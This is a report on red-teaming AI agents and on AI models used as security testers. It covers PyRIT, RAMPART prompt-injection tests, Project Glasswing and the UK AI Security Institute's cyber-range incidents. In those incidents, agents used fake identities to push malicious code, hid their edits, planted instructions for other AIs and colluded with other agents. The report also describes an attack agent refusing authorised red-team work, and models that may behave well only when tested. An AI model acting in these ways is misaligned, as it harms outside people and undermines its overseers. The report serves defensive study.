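The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, examined PyRIT for a joint project with OWASP. Its report, *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026), covers attempts to give an agent a higher role, plant false memories, change its goals and misuse its tools. The evaluators rated PyRIT's automation at over 95% for ordinary model tests, 80% for tests of how an agent responds to prompts, and 40% for checks on what the agent actually does. These percentages appear to be judgements rather than measurements.

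The low score reflects PyRIT's reliance on the text of the reply. The evaluators found that it could not observe tool calls or track an agent's internal state. An assistant that issued a forbidden refund and then apologised for being unable to help would therefore pass. The evaluators also found that PyRIT could not test several agents working together, and it had no built-in check for behaviour that changes over a long task.

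The evaluation's own examples have the same weakness. The test for false memories is a prompt stating that an administrator once allowed the model to delete logs. It writes nothing to the agent's stored memory, so it tests whether the model accepts an unverified claim but not whether an attacker could alter that memory. The role tests likewise only inform the model that it has been promoted. They don't check whether the system would grant administrator access, which matters more.

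A test plan in the appendix lists results for 20 prompts about false memories, one of which succeeded, and 20 about tool misuse, none of which did. They appear under the heading of expected output, so they may be only illustrations. Even if they are real, they are too few to support the plan's claim that a well-guarded model lets through fewer than 5% of attacks, because with no successes in 20 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be about 14%.

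Parts of the evaluation were already out of date when it appeared. Its scripts use components called orchestrators and a DuckDB database, both of which had been replaced by the time PyRIT 0.10 came out, according to Microsoft's *Releases*. That version also added a target that supports tool calls, so PyRIT may be able to record more than the evaluators thought. Version 1.0, released in July 2026, renamed more components, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT*.

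The Alliance also points out that PyRIT needs an expert to choose the goals, connect the agent, and find an attack model that doesn't refuse to write attacks.

### RAMPART: a finding becomes a test

PyRIT is for security researchers who examine a system after others have built it. RAMPART uses PyRIT's components but is for the engineers who build the agent, according to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026). These engineers write and run the tests themselves and treat a failure like any other bug. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* reports that Microsoft's teams used RAMPART internally before its release.

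Suppose a red team finds that a hidden instruction in a ticket makes the shop's assistant issue a refund. An engineer could record the finding as a test like this one, which uses pytest, a standard Python testing tool.

```python
@pytest.mark.trial(n=20, threshold=0.95)
async def test_ticket_refund(adapter):
    result = await Attacks.xpia(
        inject=hidden_ticket,
        trigger="Summarise today's tickets",
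        evaluator=ToolCalled("issue_refund"),
    ).execute_async(adapter=adapter)
    assert result, result.summary
```

RAMPART came with only one type of attack, cross-prompt injection (XPIA), which is Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. Each run goes through the following steps.

1. RAMPART places the malicious ticket where the assistant will find it.
2. It sends the assistant an ordinary request, here to summarise the day's tickets.
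3. The adapter, a short piece of code that the shop's engineers write, passes the request to the assistant and reports which tools the assistant called.
4. The evaluator checks whether the refund tool was among them. If so, the run counts as unsafe.
5. RAMPART removes the ticket, so the next run starts clean.

Microsoft's *Authoring Tests* warns that the check for a tool call never detects anything if the adapter reports only text. An attack test would then presumably pass whatever the assistant did. Next to each result, RAMPART prints how much the adapter could observe, and an engineer should read that before trusting a pass.

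### Choosing a pass mark

The first line of the test sets 20 runs and a threshold of 95%. A single unsafe run fails the whole group, whatever the threshold, according to the source code in Microsoft's *API Reference — pytest Plugin*, although 95% seems to allow one failure. The threshold only allows for runs that produce no clear verdict, for example because of a technical error. Microsoft's *pytest Integration* states the same rule, yet explains the threshold on the same page by saying that complete consistency may be unrealistic. Microsoft's launch announcement also gives the example of an action that must be safe in at least 80% of runs.

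A team that wants to allow some unsafe runs would have to calculate its own verdict from the report file RAMPART can write, and make the pipeline use that verdict instead.

Whether it should depends on how often each rule gives the wrong result. If the agent's true failure rate is *f* and the runs are independent, the chance of at most one failure in 20 runs is (1 − *f*)^20 + 20*f*(1 − *f*)^19. With *f* at 5%, the chance of no failures is 36% and the chance of exactly one is 38%, so the agent passes 74% of the time. With *f* at 20%, it passes 7% of the time. The table compares this rule with three others.

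| Rule | Agent that fails 1% of runs | 5% of runs | 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 runs, no failures (RAMPART's rule) | 82% pass | 36% | 1% |
| 20 runs, at most 1 failure | 98% | 74% | 7% |
| 20 runs, at most 4 failures (80% safe) | Nearly 100% | 99.7% | 63% |
| 100 runs, at most 2 failures | 92% | 12% | Nearly 0% |

An 80% pass mark lets through most agents that fail 20% of runs, so it is useful only for catching a severe drop in performance. Allowing only one failure catches an agent that fails 20% of runs but usually lets through one that fails 5%.

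Stricter pass marks block more releases as the number of tests grows. Suppose the shop has 50 such tests and its assistant fails 1% of runs in each. Under RAMPART's rule, all 50 tests would pass together about once in 23,000 attempts, so the shop could almost never release anything. If each test allowed one failed run, all 50 would pass together about 43% of the time, so more than half of all releases would still be blocked even though the assistant had not got worse.

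Engineers who face such alarms tend to rerun the test. With up to three tries, an assistant that fails 5% of runs passes RAMPART's strict rule 74% of the time, the same rate as a single try under the rule that allows one failure. A rerun should therefore add to the earlier results instead of replacing them.

More runs make it easier to tell failure rates apart, as the last row of the table shows, but they take time. At one minute per run, 50 tests of 100 runs would take about three and a half days one after another. Running them in parallel would be faster, but the language model would cost the same. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from 2% would take roughly 1,500 runs per test to keep each kind of error near 5%. Few teams will do that for every change, but a team could run a small set each time and the full set every night or before a release.

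The strict rule is right when ordinary code should make the failure impossible. The shop's refund service should never pay a stranger, however the model behaves. If the service works, a test of whether money moved would never fail, so the rule would raise no false alarms, and a single failure would prove that the service's check is missing or broken. RAMPART has an evaluator for such side effects as well as the one for tool calls.

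If only the model's judgement prevents a failure, no current agent has a failure rate of zero, so the team has to accept some rate based on how many attacks it expects.

### Changes in the judge

Some failures, such as an answer that insults a customer, need a judge model because no fixed rule can identify them. The measured failure rate depends on the judge as well as the agent. Suppose an agent fails in 20% of runs and the judge detects 90% of those failures. The measured rate is 18%, and under the rule allowing at most one failure in 20 runs, the agent passes about 10% of the time. If the provider updates the judge model and it then detects only half the failures, the measured rate falls to 10% and the agent passes 39% of the time, even though the agent itself has not changed.

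PyRIT's developers check their judges against replies that people have labelled. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* warns that simple accuracy can mislead. If 95 of 100 replies are refusals, a judge that always answers "refused" is 95% accurate but useless, because it misses the other five. The developers also measure how consistently a judge scores the same reply and how well the human labellers agree with one another. If the labellers disagree about what counts as harmful, a judge's disagreement with them is weak evidence that the judge is wrong.

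PyRIT gives each judge an identifier calculated from its settings, including its instructions and underlying model. A team can store the identifier with every result to avoid comparing scores from different judges. But if a provider changes a model without renaming it, the identifier will probably stay the same. To check for a change in the judge, the team can have it rescore a set of stored conversations. Because the text is identical, any difference in the verdicts comes from the judge.

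Rubinlake, a consultancy, advises against letting PyRIT's scores block a release automatically, because the scores vary and include false alarms. It recommends running PyRIT nightly or before a release and having an engineer review the results. This advice is sensible when a judge model does the scoring, but too cautious for a fixed check on a tool call or a payment, which always returns the same result for the same record.

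### Tests that go stale

A finding encoded in RAMPART stays covered only while its test can still fail, though Microsoft says in its announcement that such findings are "permanently covered" and never silently return. If an engineer renames the shop's refund tool from `issue_refund` to `create_refund`, the evaluator will still check for the old name, so the test will always pass, even if every hidden ticket succeeds.

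A test can also produce a false pass if the malicious text doesn't reach the agent. Many assistants search an index that takes time to add new documents. RAMPART lets engineers add a waiting step to allow for this, but if the wait is too short, the assistant never reads the ticket and the run counts as safe.

RAMPART's second kind of test, the probe, checks for behaviour that the agent should show. The shop's engineers could write a probe in which a customer with a valid claim asks for a refund, and use the same evaluator to confirm that the assistant calls the refund tool. The probe would fail if someone renamed the tool, if the adapter stopped reporting tool calls, or if the assistant had become "safe" by refusing all refunds. A similar pair of tickets, one harmless and one malicious, could confirm that the assistant reads what RAMPART plants.

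The wording of an attack also becomes outdated, as it did with Google's replayed attacks on Gemini. The team can keep the old ticket as a quick check and regularly use an adaptive search, such as those in PyRIT, to write new tickets for the same scenario. When Microsoft's teams respond to an incident, they also want to test a fix against variants of the original attack, since a fix that blocks only the exact wording offers little protection.

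### Finding new scenarios

People still have to come up with new scenarios, and Microsoft's red team has concluded that its own staff can't cover every language, region and specialist field. In July 2026 it announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*.

EXTRA includes unconditional gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Microsoft says it doesn't want to steer the research towards its products. Pistorius (2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000 for work led by Emily Tseng, whose laboratory studies the social side of safety. NYU (2026) reports the same amount for a group that studies the longer-term risks of highly capable models. If all 18 gifts were that large, they would total $450,000, a little less than contestants won for attacks on AI products at Pwn2Own that spring.

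The other part is a network of specialists who will red-team directly in areas where Microsoft's team lacks the language skills or expertise. New tests for Microsoft's products are more likely to come from them than from the laboratories, which are not obliged to share their findings with Microsoft.

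## AI models as testers: code scanning, attack runs and the UK incidents

Microsoft is recruiting outside specialists because its own testers can't cover everything. Language models can also do part of a tester's job, such as searching source code for flaws, planning attacks on another model and breaking into a test network. They became so much better at this in 2026 that people now struggle to check and fix flaws as fast as models find them. That July, agents in a British government test acted against people and organisations outside the test.

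### How a model searches code

A rule-based scanner reports code that resembles a known flaw. A language model can also find flaws that no rule covers, by generating a hypothesis about the code and testing it.

One entry on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) concerns a flaw in NSS, the library that Firefox uses for encrypted connections. The code had room for 22 extensions (optional connection features), but a connection could use 23. A model could find such a flaw in four steps.

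1. It reads the code that sets up a connection and notices that the two numbers differ.
2. It forms a hypothesis, which is that a connection with all 23 extensions will make the program write past the end of the reserved memory.
3. It builds a test, a small program that opens such a connection to an isolated copy of the library while a memory checker runs.
4. It runs the test. If the checker reports a write in the wrong place, the flaw is real. If not, the model has misread something and goes back to the code.

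No single line of that code looks dangerous, so a rule that searches for risky functions would miss it. A model could have found marimo's missing login check in the same way.

The method also differs from fuzzing, in which a program sends huge numbers of generated inputs to the software and watches for crashes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, the video program involved in one of the Microsoft red team's findings. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw, presumably because only unusual data triggers it.

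Models can use fuzzers too. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.6 in a sandbox with Python, debuggers and fuzzers before releasing it in February 2026. Without special instructions, the model found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code, and people validated each one.

Once the model has confirmed a flaw, it can look for the same mistake elsewhere, as researchers did by hand with the copied code in inference servers. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes a product that does this, merges reports with the same cause, and writes a small fix with a regression test for engineers to review.

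The last step works best for memory errors, because a crash or a checker's warning is clear proof. A mistake in access rules doesn't crash anything. To recognise one in the shop's refund service, the model needs the rule that customers aren't allowed to see each other's orders, and the code might not state that rule anywhere.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public because attackers could use its ability to find and exploit flaws. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software first. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)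 announced about 150 more members in June, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

The partners mostly scanned their own code, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the flaws the models report in these projects and reassess how serious they are. Confirmed flaws go to the project's maintainers. The table shows how many flaws reached each stage, according to Anthropic's first update on Glasswing (2026) and its dashboard.

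| Stage | May 2026, high or critical severity only | 2 November 2026, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

By November, people had reviewed about one in six of the possible flaws, and maintainers had patched about one in eight of those reported to them. Anthropic attributes the delay to the human work of checking, reporting and fixing flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

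The 94.2% rate includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws the maintainer will probably never fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The reviewers also gave priority to flaws that looked serious, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,000 or so. The outside firms did not check 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before they went to maintainers.

Maintainers can rate findings much lower than reviewers do. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings straight to projects that ask for it. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had not yet assessed nine. curl is an unusually hard target because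 people have audited it so heavily, and a rejected report can still describe an ordinary bug.

VulnCheck, which tracks software vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes because it uses Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings instead of the dashboard. Anthropic reveals most details in the ledger only after a disclosure deadline passes, which may explain part of the difference. VulnCheck also compares its 217 with all 37,966 possible flaws, although maintainers had heard about only 5,087 of them. It treats about 1,650 ledger entries marked "duplicate" as a sign that other people had already found those flaws, but Anthropic defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of its own findings.

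The partners' results are harder to check. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) attributes that figure to 33 organisations and adds that developers had released just over 9,300 patches for the partners' and Anthropic's findings together. Dividing the patches by the vulnerabilities gives 7%, but the share of flaws fixed may be higher because one patch can fix several. The security writer Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it.

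Anthropic's published list of flaws contains no notebook, inference server or agent framework. The closest entries are two flaws in software that isolates code. The flaw in runc, which starts containers, lets a malicious container image write files on the host machine. The flaw in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, lets code inside a virtual machine corrupt memory on the host. Teams that run an agent's code in a sandbox may depend on either program and should keep it up to date. The list doesn't show that AI software is more secure, because Anthropic names a project only after its disclosure deadline and gives its partners' results mostly as totals. Any flaws that NVIDIA found in its own AI products wouldn't appear.

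Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and others after 45. Anthropic no longer expects a flaw to stay secret for months, because another model is increasingly likely to find it. A small company like the shop will have less time to install an update before the details are public.

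### Epoch AI's review

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. The research organisation Epoch AI examined the two claims separately in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

To compare how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which give a model a known flaw and test whether it can turn the flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI says that people who found the two models equal had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview or used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

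Epoch AI had no good benchmark for finding flaws, so it counted published CVEs from 21 large organisations. In May 2026, the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs was 262% above the 2025 level. The increase may not be due to better models alone, because Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw may be a good deal easier than finding it in a large program. On curl, which several AI scanners had already examined, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

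Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. It raises fewer false alarms because it is good at exploitation, and a working attack proves that a flaw is real. This could matter more to a testing team than a longer list of flaws, because people have limited time to check them. The severity ratings still need review. Of 302 flaws that Claude rated critical on Anthropic's dashboard, the outside firms agreed with 170 and rated most of the others high.

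### Breaking into a test network

Testers use a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice, to measure how well a model carries out whole attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs several. The builders of its two earlier ranges arranged flaws into a route for the attacker to discover, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both.

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported on a harder range called Zero Energy, which has no planted route. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and software that watches each machine for attacks. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.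 GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The models received only the objective. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. This is the same cycle as in code scanning, applied to running machines.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a Windows password protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip breaking in from outside. The range also lacked the cloud services that most companies use.

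For $168, a company could send such an agent against a copy of its own network after every major change, which few could afford to do with a human red team.

### Dreadnode's agent

Other agents attack models. PyRIT still needs an expert to choose its attacks and connect its parts. The security firm Dreadnode built an agent to do much of that work, described in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. The operator writes a goal in plain language, and the agent chooses attack methods, rewrites the prompts in various ways and runs the attacks. A judge model scores the replies, and the agent sorts the results into standard categories such as OWASP's.

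In the published test, one operator used the agent to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The attacks covered 68 goals involving harmful content and bias, and 85% succeeded. Two of the three attack methods succeeded every time, including Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates. The third, which encodes prompts in base64, succeeded 75% of the time. Help Net Security suggests that the model was better at catching encoded requests, but Microsoft's red team has pointed out that a model may also fail to decode them.

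These figures are weak evidence about stronger systems, because Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025. The test used three attack methods and five ways of rewriting prompts, a small part of the toolkit, and Dreadnode's researchers say a full assessment would take days. They tested the model alone, so the results don't show what an attacker could do to a product built on it.

The agent sometimes refused to plan attacks because its underlying model took the operator's goal as a sign of harmful intent. This is a serious gap, because the refusals fall on the most sensitive subjects, such as self-harm or weapons. The researchers therefore used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 as both the attacker and the judge. The same misunderstanding can then affect both an attack and its score, so people should read a sample of the attacks scored as successful.

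Nobody has formally compared the agent with human experts. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the study and co-created PyRIT, says skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering and new kinds of attack. Dheekonda did not tell Meta about the findings before publishing them, although they included dangerous outputs word for word.

Anthropic now offers security professionals a way round such refusals. Since October, its Cyber Verification Program has had a red-team tier with weaker safeguards. Only organisations can join this tier, and they must prove who they are and use a login method that resists phishing. The login requirement is sensible, given the damage a thief could do with the tool.

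### What happened in the UK tests

In July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It tested seven models on the two ranges in 122 runs, each in a virtual machine that kept the agent away from the institute's other systems. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the filters that model developers use to block misuse. Both choices were common practice in tests meant to measure the most a model can do.

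AISI counted 19 actions, across 10 runs, in which an agent went outside the test and targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people, and tried to leave instructions where other AI systems might follow them. One agent posted public offers of cooperation to other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

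The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. It says the difference between failure and success was sometimes small and depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

AISI gives several causes. The agents had a hard goal and kept looking for ways to reach it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. But agents also went outside the test when they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to avoid social engineering or to leave outside systems alone, since earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions.

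The institute stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox, because the internet access was intentional. It can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or to what extent the agents believed that the people they contacted were part of a fictional exercise. Nine runs in 43 is not a reliable rate for Mythos 5, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and agents that reused an earlier agent's accounts were not acting independently.

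Newer models behaved better in later tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The cause could be better training, or the models could have realised they were being tested, in which case their good behaviour might not carry over to a job that looks real.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists other cases from the same year as AISI's. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its security test runs and found three in which a model had reached real systems through an outside company's test environment. In one, the model solved an exercise by publishing a malicious package on a public site, and real machines downloaded and ran it. In a test of an OpenAI model, there was no internet access according to the instructions, but there was in fact, and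 the target's made-up name matched that of a real website, which the model broke into.

### Safeguards for automated testers

AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work about two months later. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes the institute made first: tighter internet controls, monitoring during each run and a review of how it designs tests. A company that uses an agent to attack its own systems needs the same protections on a smaller scale.

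If the shop wants an agent to attack a copy of its assistant and servers, its engineers should first write a scope that lists the machines the agent may attack, the accounts it may use, the actions it may never take and the conditions for stopping. The agent's instructions should include these rules, but the engineers can't rely on them. In the OpenAI case, the model had been given wrong information about its own network, so even an agent that followed its rules could have attacked the wrong site.

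The network therefore has to enforce the scope. The test machines should be able to reach only the listed addresses, and an engineer should confirm this before the run by trying to open an outside website from one of them. Invented targets should have names that nobody can register, such as those ending in `.test`, which is reserved for testing. If the agent needs to download tools, the engineers can put copies on a local server, but that server then becomes part of the boundary. SC Media describes another OpenAI test in which models escaped through an unknown flaw in such a component, a relay for software packages, and reached Hugging Face's production systems.

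The engineers should also solve the exercise themselves or check that the intended route works, so the agent doesn't face an impossible task. After each run they should wipe the machines and replace the accounts, so the next agent can't continue from where the last one stopped.

Logs help the shop notice trouble while it is happening and investigate it later. The unsanctioned actions at AISI began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the agents themselves, and the institute discovered the actions on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic to the Tor anonymity network. If the shop learns in three months that its test network had a gap, it will need to know which runs were affected. For each run it should keep the agent's commands and network connections, the model version, the instructions and the network settings. Anthropic could search its 141,000 past runs only because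 it had kept records of them.

A stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The shop could set its network to disconnect a test machine the first time it tries to reach an unlisted address, and could pause any other runs with the same settings. The stop control should also cancel the agent's passwords, because anything the agent planted outside the machine would still work after the machine was off. Someone should test the control before the first real run.

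eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* also recommends human approval for code changes and messages to outsiders. Such approvals should be rare in an isolated test, which makes it more likely that people will read the requests.

Finally, a person should reproduce each finding before it goes to the engineers who will fix it. The reviewer runs the agent's test on a fresh copy of the system, checks that an outsider could reach the flaw, and looks for an earlier report with the same cause. This takes time, so the shop should match the size of its scans to the number of findings it can check. If one engineer can check ten a day, a scan that produces 200 will take 20 working days to review. The shop would do better to scan one part of its code at a time, starting with the refund service.
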